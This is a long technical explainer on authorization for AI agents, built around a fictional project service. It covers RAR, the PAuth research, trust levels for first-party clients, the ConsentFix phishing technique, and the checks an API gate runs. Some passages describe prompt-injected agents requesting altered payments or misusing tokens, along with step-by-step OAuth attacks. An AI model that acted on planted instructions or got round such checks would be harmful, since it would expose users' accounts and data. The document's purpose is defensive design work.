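The `type` determines which other fields may appear and what they mean. `actions` and `identifier` are among the standard's common fields, while `latest_deadline` is specific to the project service. The consent screen can now show Maya that the agent wants to change Harbour's deadline to a date no later than 30 October. The grant covers one of the 72 pairs and limits the value. The same parameter works with CIBA, which sends an approval request to a user's phone, so it could limit an approved deletion to a single project.

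A fixed date limits how far an agent can move a deadline, though the agent could still choose any earlier date. A limit of "up to 14 days later" would let the agent move the deadline by 14 days several times, unless the service kept a record of the original date. The service should also make the limit a required field, because the authorization server must reject a request that contains unknown fields or lacks required ones. A client that misspells the field will then get an error instead of a token without the limit.

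The values in one object also apply in every combination, as APIs and scopes do in a token exchange. A client that only wants to read contacts and write photos has to send two objects, because a single object would also request permission to write contacts and read photos.

The service also needs new code for every type. There is no standard way to tell whether one set of details permits more than another, so the authorization server needs its own rules to decide whether a new request goes beyond what Maya approved. An outside agent that has never connected to the project service won't have any information about the `project_change` type. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, June 2026 draft) proposes a way for clients to discover such types and to find out when the details they sent are insufficient.

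Finally, the API has to receive the details and check them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. If the agent writes to Bob instead, the mail service finds the credential valid and can't detect that he is the wrong recipient. The project service would have the same problem if it put both the Harbour details and `projects:edit` into a token and its API checked only the scope. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that an API use scopes or authorization details but not both.

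### Deriving permission from the task itself

RAR works well when the agent knows the values in advance, but Sharma and colleagues argue that agents often don't. A scope authorizes an operator, such as "transfer", but the user asked for an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob", which includes the values. They argue that finer scopes can't fix this, because there are far too many possible values to give each its own scope, and some don't exist until the agent has done part of the work, such as the amount in "a quarter of my card balance".

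A spending cap doesn't solve this either. A $500 cap would allow an agent to pay $499 even if its user had authorized only $100. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat caps and similar policies as a separate layer that complements task authorization but doesn't replace it.

They are too dismissive of RAR, which they say amounts to confirming every call. One RAR request can contain several objects, so Maya could approve five known changes on a single screen, and a field like `latest_deadline` can allow a range of dates. Their objection holds for values that depend on the result of an earlier call, especially a call to another service.

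Their alternative is called PAuth (Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization). The user approves the task, and each service works out for itself which requests the task implies. In their main example, a user tells an agent to check a Citi credit card balance and, if it is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from a Chase account:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it unnoticed. The agent's side passes it to both banks.
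2. At each bank, a language model translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The bank never runs this program.
3. Ordinary software extracts from the program the call that the bank should expect, with its conditions. Sharma and colleagues call this a "natural language slice". Chase's slice permits a payment to the user's Citi card of a quarter of the balance, provided the balance is over $1,000.
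4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records the value and the call that produced it.
5. The agent sends Chase a payment request with Citi's envelope attached. Chase verifies the signature, checks the condition, calculates $300 and compares this with the request.

If a planted instruction leads the agent to request $301, or a payment to someone else, Chase asks the user whether she wants that exact payment. The agent can't fake the balance because it doesn't have Citi's signing key.

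### How well PAuth worked

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping. Most of the tasks came from AgentDojo, a set of tests for prompt injection. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing an important value, using a tool the task didn't need or skipping a condition.

PAuth stopped all 634. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks finished without further approval. The other 29 were unclear. One, for example, was a request to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels", which the researchers replaced with two named channels. Once they had reworded the unclear tasks, all 100 finished without further approval. The results were the same on a second platform, where each service ran separately. The language model cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, and each participating service has to pay for its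 own model use.

The figures are good, but Sharma and colleagues say that "stopped" means the service asked the user for permission. An attack fails only if the user says no, and a hijacked agent that kept trying could prompt her so often that it brings back the fatigue PAuth is supposed to prevent. The three kinds of departure also don't include repeating a permitted call, such as paying Bob his $100 twice.

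PAuth's guarantee depends on five assumptions: the user sees an authentic interface, the connections are secure, each service's model translates the task correctly, each service provides accurate data, and the user reviews every task carefully before submitting it. The last assumption is in tension with the argument that users won't check individual calls. Users can review one sentence they wrote much more easily than five calls, but the agent may have rewritten the sentence. If Maya asks for an email to "the third address in my contacts file", the agent is supposed to look up the address and put it, highlighted, into the text for her to confirm. Anyone who can change the file can then get a false address into the task, and only Maya can catch it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* raises a similar concern, that a manipulated prompt may lead to a slice broader than the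 user intended.

The translation could also go wrong. Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistake would almost always cause an unnecessary prompt, because a wrong rule is very unlikely to match an attacker's account number and amount by accident. This is convincing for bank transfers but less so for the project service, where the choices are few and similar in meaning. If Maya writes "wrap up Harbour", a model might read this as permission to archive the project when she only wanted the status changed. If the agent and the service used the same model, they could make the same mistake, and the check would pass. Sharma and colleagues tested mostly clear instructions and treat ambiguity as a separate problem.

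Checking requests against the task also reduces privacy, because each service has to see the task. In the prototype, every connected service receives the full text, so if Maya's task mentions a colleague's redundancy, her bank can read about it.

### Letting a model choose the scopes

Other researchers keep ordinary scopes and automate the choice among them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system by El Helou and colleagues that issues tokens with the scopes whose meaning best matches the task. According to Xu, MiniScope selects permissions that cover the agent's plan by minimising a cost function, then asks the user to approve the result.

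Existing services need few changes, but the selection can't be finer than the scope list. Even the best choice for Harbour's deadline, `projects:edit`, permits 36 pairs. Errors are also more dangerous than in PAuth, because if a model picks `members:manage` unnecessarily, the token contains an extra permission and nothing prompts the user later.

Xu gave six frontier models tasks, each with a list of permission sets that would all suffice, some larger than necessary, and asked them to pick the set that granted the least. The models chose a minimal set in 99% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22% of decisions they took a set that another option matched or beat on all four of Xu's measures of risk: total operations, operations that change something, services reached and administrative access. In a separate test with only minimal sets, the models picked the one with the fewest operations 55% of the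 time when they saw just the names, and 80% when they also saw how many operations each set allowed. So a service that wants models to choose well should publish what each scope gives access to. Real agents compose their own requests instead of picking from a list, and may do worse.

Choosing scopes after the plan is made also skips the question of whether a different plan would need less access. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* compares two ways of preparing the same report, one that processes approved records locally and one that sends a larger dataset to an outside service. A system could give the second plan exactly the permissions it needs and still grant far more than the report required. The agent should first look for a plan that works with the permissions it already has.

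A person can write the permissions instead. In the experiments in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), the researchers listed the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the model could not write or extend them. This removes the model's judgement from the decision, but it only suits work that somebody can describe in advance, like the nightly report.

### One consent for a whole workflow

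In an individual IETF draft from August 2026, Jia and Peng propose a way to reduce the number of consent prompts. Each tool's description would list the scopes the tool requires and identify its authorization server. Before starting, the agent would collect the scopes its planned steps require, group them by authorization server and remove duplicates. If one scope includes another under a server's rules, the agent would drop the narrower one. For example, if `drive.write` includes read access, a workflow that reads and updates a document and creates calendar events would need only `drive.write` and `calendar.write`. The user would then consent once for each authorization server.

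This avoids a half-finished job when a permission is missing, and it shows Maya the permissions for the whole task together. But it depends on the plan being right. An agent that revises its plan halfway will still need step-up authorization, and one that plans cautiously may ask for scopes it never uses. Aggregation also gives the agent the permissions for the last step from the start, whereas step-up would delay them. If the agent had to read strangers' comments before deleting anything, it would already hold `projects:delete` while reading them.

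The approaches place trust in different components:

| Approach | What it gains | What the service or user must also trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scopes with step-up | The agent starts with little, using ordinary OAuth | The client, to give up scopes it has finished with |
| Rich Authorization Requests | One approval can fix the action, the project and a limit | New code for each type, in both the authorization server and the API |
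| Scopes chosen by a model | Less work for users, with existing scopes | The model's reading of the task or the agent's plan |
| Scope aggregation | Fewer prompts and fewer interrupted jobs | The tools' published scope lists and the agent's plan |
| PAuth | The service checks exact values, including calculated ones | A model at every service, other services' signed data and the user's review of the task |

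The project service can combine the established methods now. The six scopes in its list are enough for everyday work, with the agent starting from `projects:read` and getting the others through step-up. For deletions and membership changes, the service should use authorization details that name the project, in a separate token that expires within minutes. Scope aggregation is worth trying for reading and routine edits, where getting a permission before it is needed does little harm. PAuth makes most sense where a wrong value would do serious harm and the task is easy to state exactly, as with payments. But it is still a research prototype, and few of Maya's instructions to her agent are that exact.

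## Giving first-party agents a higher trust level

The project service can offer its scopes to different clients on different terms. When Maya opens the built-in assistant, she expects it to read her projects straight away. Having to give the project company permission to see data it already stores would only puzzle her. Providers often give their own clients privileges that outside clients don't get. But the service attaches these privileges to a client ID, and it can't always verify whose program is using that ID.

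### Why providers trust their own software

The company wrote the assistant's code, so it can check, for example, that the assistant never writes a token to a log. If the company finds a fault, it can fix the copy on its servers the same afternoon, but it would have to ask the maker of Maya's outside agent for a fix and wait. If the assistant damages a customer's projects, the customer also knows that the company is responsible and has a contract with it.

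These reasons justify some extra trust, but less than companies tend to give. The company controls the assistant's code but can't predict everything the language model will propose, and a planted comment can mislead the assistant as easily as it can mislead an outside agent. The company can correct problems quickly only on its own servers, since customers may run an old version of its desktop application for months. A contract may help a customer claim compensation, but it doesn't prevent the damage.

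The most visible privilege is pre-approved consent. The provider approves a client's scopes for all users in advance, so nobody sees a consent screen. Microsoft does this for Azure CLI, a command-line program for managing its cloud services. According to NVISO's *ConsentFix (a.k.a. AuthCodeFix)*, an analysis of an attack on such programs, Microsoft wants them to work for every user without an administrator's help. Skipping needless consent screens may also make people more likely to read the remaining ones.

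Providers also keep some scopes for their own clients. In *ConsentFix*, a report for the browser-security company Push Security, Jennings (2025) says Microsoft's clients can receive undocumented scopes, internal scopes for Microsoft's own operations, and permissions for administrative functions. A milder example is the project company's `summaries:write` scope, which only its reporting agent needs.

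Exempting clients from security policies is riskier. Companies that use Microsoft Entra can set Conditional Access rules, which may require people to sign in from a managed device or a trusted location. *ConsentFix debrief* (Green, 2026) lists 11 Microsoft clients known to be excluded from these rules, either always or only when they request particular scopes. An administrator may believe that a rule covers every sign-in and not learn of an exclusion until somebody exploits it.

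### Four trust levels for the project service

The project company can write its privileges down as trust levels instead of scattering exceptions through its code. Using the scopes it has already defined, it might set these four:

| Trust level | Evidence the service requires | Most it can do | What the user has to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | None | Read public project templates | Nothing, since no user's data is involved |
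| Registered outside client | Registration in advance, or a metadata document on a domain the maker controls | `projects:read`, `tasks:write`, `projects:edit` | Each scope, on a screen that shows the maker's domain |
| Approved partner | A contract, a recent security review, and a private key or certificate that the client uses for every token request | The same, plus `projects:archive`, and `members:manage` or `projects:delete` for one named project at a time | Each scope, and every membership change and deletion separately |
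| First-party | The company's own code, running on its own servers and proving its identity with a key or workload credential | The same as a partner, plus internal scopes such as `summaries:write` | Nothing for reading, editing and tasks, but every archiving, membership change and deletion |

The authorization server stores the trust level in its record of each client and applies it when it issues a token. The level limits which scopes the client can get, and the user can't override it. Under this table, Maya can no longer give her outside agent `projects:delete` unless its maker becomes an approved partner. Some users will find this irritating, but the limit is there because the service knows little more about the agent than the domain behind it, and a malicious program on Maya's laptop could copy the agent's client ID. A client that used dynamic registration should get no more than `projects:read`.

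A partner's contract and security review give the company someone to call when something goes wrong, but they don't protect the partner's agent from prompt injection. The key makes it much harder for another program to use the partner's client ID. The approval should expire, perhaps after a year, because the partner will keep changing its agent.

The first-party level depends on where a program runs as well as who wrote it. The assistant and the reporting agent run on the company's servers and can prove their identity. The company's desktop application is a public client and can't prove its identity, so it belongs with the registered outside clients even though the same developers wrote it. Its users will see a consent screen when they first sign in, which seems a minor inconvenience.

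Suppose Maya makes the same three requests through three different clients, and each client's own policy allows them:

| Maya's request | Her outside agent (registered) | A partner's agent | The built-in assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move Harbour's deadline | Allowed once she has approved `projects:edit` | Allowed once she has approved `projects:edit` | Allowed with no consent screen |
| Delete Harbour | Refused | Allowed if she approves this deletion | Allowed if she approves this deletion |
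| Open the redundancy plan | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The service refuses the last request every time because Maya herself can't open the plan. An anonymous client couldn't do any of the three.

### What a first-party token proves

The project API can verify that the company's authorization server issued a valid first-party token for the client ID of a first-party client, but it can't verify that the company's software now holds the token. The token is strong evidence of this for the reporting agent, which proved its identity with a key a few minutes earlier, but weak evidence for the desktop application, because any program can use that application's client ID.

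In August 2026, a British consultant noticed that the usage allowance on his Claude subscription was running down while he wasn't using it. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic investigated and told him someone had used a stolen session key to obtain tokens for Claude Code, its own coding program. His account was connected to an outside service that processed other people's requests, though Anthropic couldn't establish how that service got access. By this account, Anthropic's own server issued the thief new, genuine first-party tokens, so the thief didn't need to take one from a copy of Claude Code.

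Like any access token, a first-party token doesn't show that the user wanted a particular action. Pre-approved consent makes it even weaker evidence, because Maya approved her outside agent's scopes at least once, but nobody asked her to approve the assistant's.

### How ConsentFix turned pre-approval against Microsoft's customers

In December 2025, Jennings described a phishing campaign that Push Security had found on compromised websites, and named the technique ConsentFix. The attackers led people through a real Microsoft sign-in for Azure CLI and tricked them into handing over the resulting authorization code. Because Azure CLI can't securely store a client secret, the attackers could exchange the code for a token on their own machines. PKCE doesn't prevent this attack, because the attackers had started the login themselves.

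Microsoft's system treated whoever redeemed a code for Azure CLI as running Azure CLI for the person who had signed in. An attacker controlled the program that collected the token, but the user, the sign-in page and the client ID were all genuine, so the sign-in showed no obvious sign of the attack.

The victims saw no consent screen because Microsoft had approved Azure CLI in advance for every customer organisation. NVISO points out that this approval covers even people who have never used the program, so the attackers could use an accountant's login as well as an engineer's. Anyone already signed in to Microsoft in their browser could complete the process without entering a password or a second factor.

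A consent screen might not have stopped the attack. Some people would have wondered why a web page claiming to check whether they were human needed Azure CLI, but the name of a genuine Microsoft product would have reassured others. The wider mistake was probably giving everyone access to a powerful administrative tool that only a few people need.

Conditional Access rules didn't prevent this attack either. NVISO explains that they apply to the user's sign-in, but exchanging the code for a token doesn't trigger a new check. An employee could therefore satisfy every rule from a managed laptop in the office, and an attacker could then collect the token from another country.

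Little is known about the victims, and neither Jennings nor Green says how many accounts were compromised. Jennings writes that the campaign targeted several Push customers and that Push blocked it before they could interact with it. The pages checked each visitor's email address and continued only if its domain was on a list of targets. He reports sign-ins from the United States and Indonesia "immediately after compromise", but doesn't identify the account, which may have been a test account. Green says that the campaign appears to be linked to APT29, a hacking group affiliated with the Russian state, and that other researchers who worked with Push support this. Push sells protection against this kind of attack, which is a reason for some caution about its account of its own success, though other security specialists have reproduced the technique.

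Within days, the security researcher John Hammond demonstrated a smoother version of the technique that made victims more likely to comply. Researchers then found other Microsoft clients open to the same attack, including Teams, Visual Studio Code and Azure PowerShell. Green's list of 11 covers only the vulnerable clients that also have known policy exclusions. VPN Central's *ConsentFix v3 Toolkit Automates OAuth Attacks Against Microsoft Azure Accounts* draws on Push's research to describe a third version, which automates much of the work, from creating believable personas to collecting tokens. In July 2026, Antipov's *Касперский обнаружил технику ConsentFix, позволяющую взламывать аккаунты Microsoft 365 без пароля* reported that the security company Kaspersky had also detected the technique.

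### Can a customer block a first-party client?

Administrators can limit who uses some of Microsoft's first-party clients, so Jennings's statement that these clients "cannot be deleted or blocked" is too strong, at least for blocking. MSEndpointMgr's *ConsentFix*, a guide by an independent consultant whom Microsoft recognises as an expert, explains that an administrator can require "user assignment" for Azure CLI and several similar clients. Entra then refuses anyone who isn't assigned to the client, with the error `AADSTS50105`. NVISO recommends the same setting and links to Microsoft's instructions for restricting an application to a set of users. Green later wrote, more accurately, that customers can't restrict these clients in the same way as third-party ones.

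Suppose a company has 2,000 employees and 20 of them use Azure CLI. User assignment cuts the number of possible victims for that client from 2,000 to 20, but those 20 are likely to be administrators and developers, whose accounts are the most valuable to an attacker. According to both guides, an assigned user who falls for the trick can still hand over a working code.

User assignment can also lock out people who need the client. MSEndpointMgr says that a client has no entry in a company's directory until somebody first uses it, so a missing entry would suggest that nobody there uses it. A reader who had tried this replied that people may be using a client even when the entry is missing, and advised checking the sign-in logs first. Some clients are much harder to restrict than Azure CLI, since a company that relies on Teams, for example, can hardly limit it to 20 people.

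NVISO also suggests allowing sign-ins to these clients only from trusted locations and managed devices, which it expects to greatly reduce the attack surface. This seems optimistic, because an employee who signs in from the office already meets both conditions. MSEndpointMgr makes a better case for location rules by pointing out that they can later stop an attacker from using a stolen refresh token from another location. But an attacker can still do a great deal of damage in an hour with the first access token, as MSEndpointMgr also notes.

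The project company can make this easier for its own customers. Each of its programs should have a separate client ID with its own list of scopes, so that an administrator can restrict the desktop application without cutting off the built-in assistant. For new customers, the powerful clients should be closed by default to everyone except the people the customer names. Naming them takes each administrator a few minutes. Microsoft's default avoided that work, but administrators had to find out for themselves which clients needed closing.

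### Subscription tokens reserved for the provider's own client

In ConsentFix, attackers used a first-party client ID against the account holder's wishes. In 2026, by contrast, paying customers of two AI companies wanted other programs to use their first-party tokens, and the companies objected.

Anthropic sells flat-rate subscriptions that cover Claude Code, and charges by usage for its API. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, let people use it with one of these subscriptions. According to VentureBeat, it sent headers that led Anthropic's servers to identify it as Claude Code. One user estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices, while a Max subscription cost $200.

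In January, Anthropic blocked these programs. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the company had tightened its safeguards against "spoofing" because outside programs cause bugs and usage patterns that it can't diagnose. This is the usual argument for trusting one's own software, since a provider can fix only the code it controls. The company's abuse filters also banned some customers by mistake. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that an Anthropic employee had confirmed that all known bans had been lifted.

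In April, Anthropic stopped subscriptions from covering tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that can run agents around the clock. Customers could still use these tools if they paid by usage. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, gave capacity as the reason in Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026): "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." In May, the company announced a separate monthly credit for agent use, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan, VentureBeat (2026) reported. Anthropic paused that change on 15 June.

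Anthropic's current rules for third-party applications are hard to determine. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) states that these applications still draw on the subscription's limits. Yet Anthropic's legal terms for Claude Code reserve subscription logins for the company's own applications, forbid outside developers from routing requests through customers' subscriptions, and allow Anthropic to enforce this without notice. In July, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) quoted a warning in Pi, another coding agent, that its use was charged by the token and not to the plan. The rules may differ according to how a program connects. Anthropic's documentation had caused similar confusion before. Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* describes an update that banned subscription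 tokens in any other product, after which Anthropic said that nothing was changing.

Google went further and suspended customers. In mid-February, people who had used OpenClaw with tokens from Antigravity, Google's coding tool, began to lose access. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that they included subscribers paying $250 a month, who complained that they had no warning and no obvious way to appeal. Varun Mohan said for Google that it had cut off only Antigravity, but PiunikaWeb (2026) found users who disputed this. In the forum thread *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a suspended customer posted a reply from Google's support staff saying that the suspension also covered Gemini CLI, Google's command-line client, so Mohan probably understated how much Google had cut off. Some users said they had lost their whole Google accounts, but the one email that PiunikaWeb describes doesn't mention OpenClaw,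 so it doesn't establish the cause.

Google later announced in another forum thread, *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, that it was automatically lifting the bans on all affected accounts. It kept the rule, and the terms for its *Gemini CLI* still give OpenClaw as an example of a violation that can lead to suspension.

Many developers objected strongly. David Heinemeier Hansson, creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called Anthropic's January block "very customer hostile". Theo Browne, a developer who makes programming videos, said the May plan would cut some subscribers' usage by a factor of 25. Invidious Musings preferred OpenCode's interface and argued that a company that locks customers into its own client has less reason to improve it. A more sympathetic developer wrote on X, in a post VentureBeat quoted, that the block was as gentle as it could have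 been, since Anthropic could have closed people's accounts or billed them at API prices.

The companies' concerns about price and capacity are fair, since an agent that runs all night costs far more to serve than a person typing questions. But OAuth doesn't require this restriction, and OpenAI worked with OpenCode so that ChatGPT subscribers could use their plans there. Anthropic and Google chose the restriction for commercial reasons, and a client ID is a poor tool for enforcing it. An outside program can copy the ID and the headers, so the provider has to guess from traffic patterns which program is connecting, and it will sometimes punish the wrong customer.

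The project service, too, has a security reason to keep first-party tokens out of other programs. If Maya copied the assistant's token into an outside agent, the agent would get scopes that no consent screen had shown her, and perhaps internal scopes that she couldn't have granted it. The service should refuse requests that outside agents make with the assistant's token when it can detect them, return an error that explains how to connect properly, and leave her account open. It should also offer outside agents a supported credential that works well enough, so that people have less reason to borrow the assistant's token.

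### Using trust levels safely

A trust level can reduce the number of times the service asks for approval, and it can raise the ceiling on what a client may request. It should never settle a request by itself. The dangerous version is a single line in the gate:

```text
if client is first-party: allow
```

This rule skips the checks on scopes, the user's permissions and the agent's policy. Anyone who obtains a first-party token could open the redundancy plan or delete any project, no matter who the token names.

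The safer version applies the trust level when the authorization server issues the token, and leaves the intersection rule in place for every request:

```text
scopes issued = scopes requested ∩ scopes approved ∩ ceiling for the trust level
allowed       = scopes issued ∩ user's permissions ∩ agent's policy
```

Maya may approve the scopes with a click, or the company may approve them in advance. Either way, the assistant can reach only the nine projects that both she and its policy allow, and it still needs her approval to delete any of them.

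These checks wouldn't stop somebody from tricking Maya into handing over an authorization code and then doing whatever the token and her permissions allow, but they do limit the damage. If the code was issued to the company's desktop application, the thief could read and edit her projects but couldn't delete them or add an outsider, because that application is at the registered level.

The reporting agent needs the strictest limits because it has no user whose permissions could narrow its access. The maximum scopes for first-party agents would let it request `projects:edit` without a consent screen where someone could refuse. The company should therefore register it for only `projects:read` and `summaries:write`, and have the authorization server reject requests for any other scope.

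## Checking the token and deciding each request

The authorization server limits a client when it issues a token, but it never receives the request to delete Harbour. That request goes to the project API, which must decide whether to carry it out. The gate makes this decision on every call, even if it allowed a request from the same agent a second earlier.

### Ten checks in a fixed order

For an access token in JWT form, the gate could work like this:

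```text
read the access token             if there is none: 401, listing the scopes needed

Is this a valid access token for this API?
 1  signature and token type are valid             else 401 invalid_token
 2  iss is the company's authorization server      else 401 invalid_token
 3  aud includes this API                          else 401 invalid_token
 4  exp is still in the future                     else 401 invalid_token

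May this caller do this, to this object, now?
 5  nobody has blocked the client or actor         else 403
 6  the token has the scope the action needs       else 403 insufficient_scope
 7  the user may do this to this object            else 403 or 404
 8  the agent's policy allows it                   else 403
 9  the client's trust level allows it             else 403
10  any approval the action needs is on record     else 403 approval_required

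carry out the action and mark the approval as used, in one transaction
```

The first four checks follow *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Bertocci, 2021), an internet standard. If a token fails any of them, the service returns the error `invalid_token`. The standard leaves the rest of the decision to each service. MCP recommends a reply for a missing scope, but the other later checks are designed for the project service and are not part of the standard.

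The gate should check the token's signature with the public keys of the authorization server it already trusts, never with keys from an address inside the token. It must reject a token whose header gives `none` as the signing algorithm, since such a token has no signature. It must also check that the header gives the type as `at+jwt`, which marks an access token, because an ID token can pass the signature check if the authorization server signs both kinds of token with the same keys.

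Each failure usually has a different cause, and the client should respond accordingly:

| Failed check | Usual cause | What the client should do |
|---|---|---|
| Signature or type | Somebody altered the token, or the client sent an ID token | Get a proper access token |
| Issuer | The token comes from another authorization server | Look up the right server and start there |
| Audience | The token is for a different API | Request a token for this one |
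| Expiry | The token is too old (the gate may allow a few minutes for clocks that differ) | Use the refresh token, or sign the user in again |
| Client | The company has blocked this agent | Stop |
| Scope | The user never granted this permission | Ask for it through step-up, or stop if there is no user |
| User's permission | The user couldn't do this herself | Tell the user |
| Agent's policy | The organisation limits this agent | Tell the user, who can ask an administrator |
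| Trust level | The client's level has dropped since it got the token | Stop, and contact the service |
| Approval | Nobody has approved this particular action | Send the user to the approval page |

The gate checks the scope before it looks up the project, so a client without `projects:read` can't use the replies to find out which projects exist. It checks for approval last, so the service doesn't ask Maya to approve a request it would refuse anyway.

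This order can cause a pointless consent prompt. Suppose the outside agent lacks `projects:edit` and tries to change a project that Maya can only read. The API returns `insufficient_scope`, Maya grants the scope, and the retry still fails. The gate could avoid this by running the remaining checks before it responds and returning a plain 403 if any of them fails. The client would learn slightly more about Maya's permissions, which seems acceptable once it can read her projects.

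The reporting agent's token doesn't name a user, so at the seventh check the gate should look up the agent's own permissions. Code that skips this check whenever it finds no user would give unattended agents the widest access.

The trust-level check can only refuse a request. The authorization server has already applied the client's ceiling, so this check mostly catches later changes. If a partner's security review lapses at 09:30 and its agent has a token that expires at 10:00, the gate can immediately stop the agent from archiving projects.

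An approval record should name the user, the client, the action and the project, and it should work only once. If the service archived Harbour and then crashed before it marked the approval as used, Maya could restore the project and a delayed retry could archive it again. The service should therefore perform the action and mark the approval as used in the same transaction.

### Choosing between 401, 403 and 404

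The API should return 401 when the client needs a valid token, 403 when the token is valid but doesn't permit the request, and 400 when the request is malformed. If it wrongly returns 401 when Maya isn't allowed to open a project, the agent will fetch a new token, fail again and perhaps repeat the cycle.

Sending `insufficient_scope` for every 403 is also a mistake, because the client will ask Maya for scopes that can't help. The Model Context Protocol specification limits clients to a few retries, but she may see several pointless consent screens before the client stops. The gate should use that error only when a further scope could make the request succeed. Because some scopes include others, it also has to avoid requesting a narrow scope when the token already has a broader one that covers it.

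For a project the user can't open, 404 ("not found") is often better than 403 ("forbidden"). A 403 reply confirms that the project exists, and a name such as "Redundancies 2027" reveals a lot by itself. The 404 reply must match the reply for a project that doesn't exist, including the error text, because the agent may put that text into the model's context.

`approval_required` is the project service's own error code, so an outside agent won't recognise it unless the service documents it. The reply should include the address of the approval page and a short description generated from the pending operation.

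### A token for the wrong server

Suppose the project company runs a separate search server, `search.projects.example`. It uses the same authorization server as the project API and also accepts `projects:read`. Maya's outside agent has a token for the search server, and somebody presents that token to the project API. The signature, issuer, expiry time and scope all pass the API's checks, and only the `aud` claim shows that the token is for a different server.

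Audience checking matters because every server receives working tokens from its callers. An attacker who breaks into the search server can collect these tokens and use them to read projects directly, unless the project API checks `aud` and rejects them with a 401. With that check, the attacker can do only what the search server itself can do.

The audience comes from the client, which names the server it wants to call in the `resource` parameter. An MCP client must send this parameter both when it opens the consent page and when it redeems the code, even if the authorization server doesn't support it. Under Bertocci's standard, the authorization server should copy the value into `aud`, and must use a default if the client sends none. It must also give each API a distinct audience. If the search server and the project API shared the value `projects.example`, both would accept the stolen tokens.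 A token that lists both servers in `aud` has the same weakness.

Small differences in spelling, such as a trailing slash, can make the check fail. An address is valid with or without the slash, though the specification recommends leaving it out. If the authorization server writes one form and the API expects the other, every request gets a 401. A developer under pressure may then turn the check off, but the right fix is to make the two values match.

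MCP servers have had to check each token's audience since June 2025, although *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) presents the July 2026 revision as turning lessons from audience confusion into firm requirements. In September 2026, WorkOS described the check as "still widely omitted", so the wording of the rule is probably not the main problem.

### Why a server must not forward the token it received

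Suppose the project company offers its API to agents through an MCP server, and Maya's outside agent asks that server to put Harbour's deadline in her calendar, which another company runs. The project server already has Maya's token from the incoming request, so the easiest solution would be to call the calendar API with it.

MCP calls this token passthrough and forbids it. Its *Security Best Practices* (2025) already described it as explicitly forbidden. A calendar API that checks a token's audience would reject the token, but one that doesn't might accept it, and the calendar company would then hold a token that works at the project API. The company's logs could also attribute the call to the outside agent instead of the project server that sent it, which would confuse anyone who later investigated a wrong entry.

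Passthrough also happens when an MCP server wraps a third-party API, accepting tokens that agents obtained for that API and relaying them. The current edition of the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that the server may be unable to read such a token, and so can't tell its clients apart. Someone with a stolen token can use the server as a relay to extract data. Clients may also bypass rate limits or request checks that the API relied on the MCP server to enforce.

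What the project server should obtain instead depends on whose API it needs to call:

- **Another company's API:** The project server becomes an OAuth client of the calendar company. Maya signs in at the calendar's authorization server and allows the project service to add entries. The project server keeps the resulting token and never gives it to the outside agent.
- **Another API of the same company:** The project server uses token exchange. It authenticates as itself, sends the incoming token to the authorization server and receives a new one for the search server. The new token should name Maya as the subject and the project server as the current actor.
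- **Work that doesn't depend on a user's permissions:** The project server uses its own credential, for example to look up public holidays. If it used that credential to fetch private data for Maya, it could become a confused deputy.

In the calendar case, the project server probably uses one client ID for all its users, and this allows another attack:

1. Maya connects her calendar through the project server. The calendar's authorization server stores a cookie in her browser to remember that she consented.
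2. An attacker uses dynamic registration to create a new client at the project server, with a callback address that the attacker controls. The attacker sends Maya a link that starts a login for this client.
3. Maya clicks the link, and the project server sends her browser to the calendar's authorization server under its usual client ID.
4. The calendar's server finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
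5. The project server's login system sends an authorization code to the attacker's callback address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can then use Maya's calendar through the project server.

The calendar company can't easily stop this, because it deals with only one client and Maya approved that client. The project server must therefore show its own consent page for each new client before it sends her to the calendar. The page has to name the client, list the calendar scopes and show the callback address.

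### Where the gate has to sit

The project company could leave `delete_project` off the list of tools it shows Maya's outside agent. This is worth doing because it makes the model less likely to attempt a call that the API would refuse. But the operation still exists, and the model could still try to call it if the agent's application has kept an older list or a planted comment contains the tool's name. Anyone with the token can also call the API from a short script, without using a model.

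An instruction in the prompt can also fail when the model is misled, but a missing permission still blocks the action. Ibrahim and Li give the example of an agent that reads a document containing an instruction to push a company's code to production. The text may affect the agent's reasoning, but the agent has permission only to read documents, so the push fails.

Their design puts the checks in the software through which agents call tools. That could work for the built-in assistant, whose software the project company controls. But another company can change or remove a check in the software of Maya's outside agent, so the resource server has to make its own check to protect the project service.

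Every route to the data needs the same protection. If the MCP server runs all ten checks but the API behind it accepts any call from the office network, an attacker on that network can bypass the checks by calling the API directly. A gateway in front of several APIs can check signatures, issuers, audiences, expiry times and scopes, but it usually can't check whether Maya may open Harbour, because that information is in the project database. The project API should therefore run the object checks itself, as close to the database as practical.

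The server also has to check the token on every request, because MCP's July 2026 revision has no sessions and the client sends its token each time. A server that needs to remember something between requests returns a handle, such as the number of an import job, and the agent sends it back later. If the server treated the handle as proof of identity, an attacker who guessed `import-7731` could take over Maya's import. The MCP guidance recommends storing each handle with the user ID from the verified token. If Tomas's agent then sends Maya's handle, the server finds no matching import under his ID.

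### Making a decision and enforcing it

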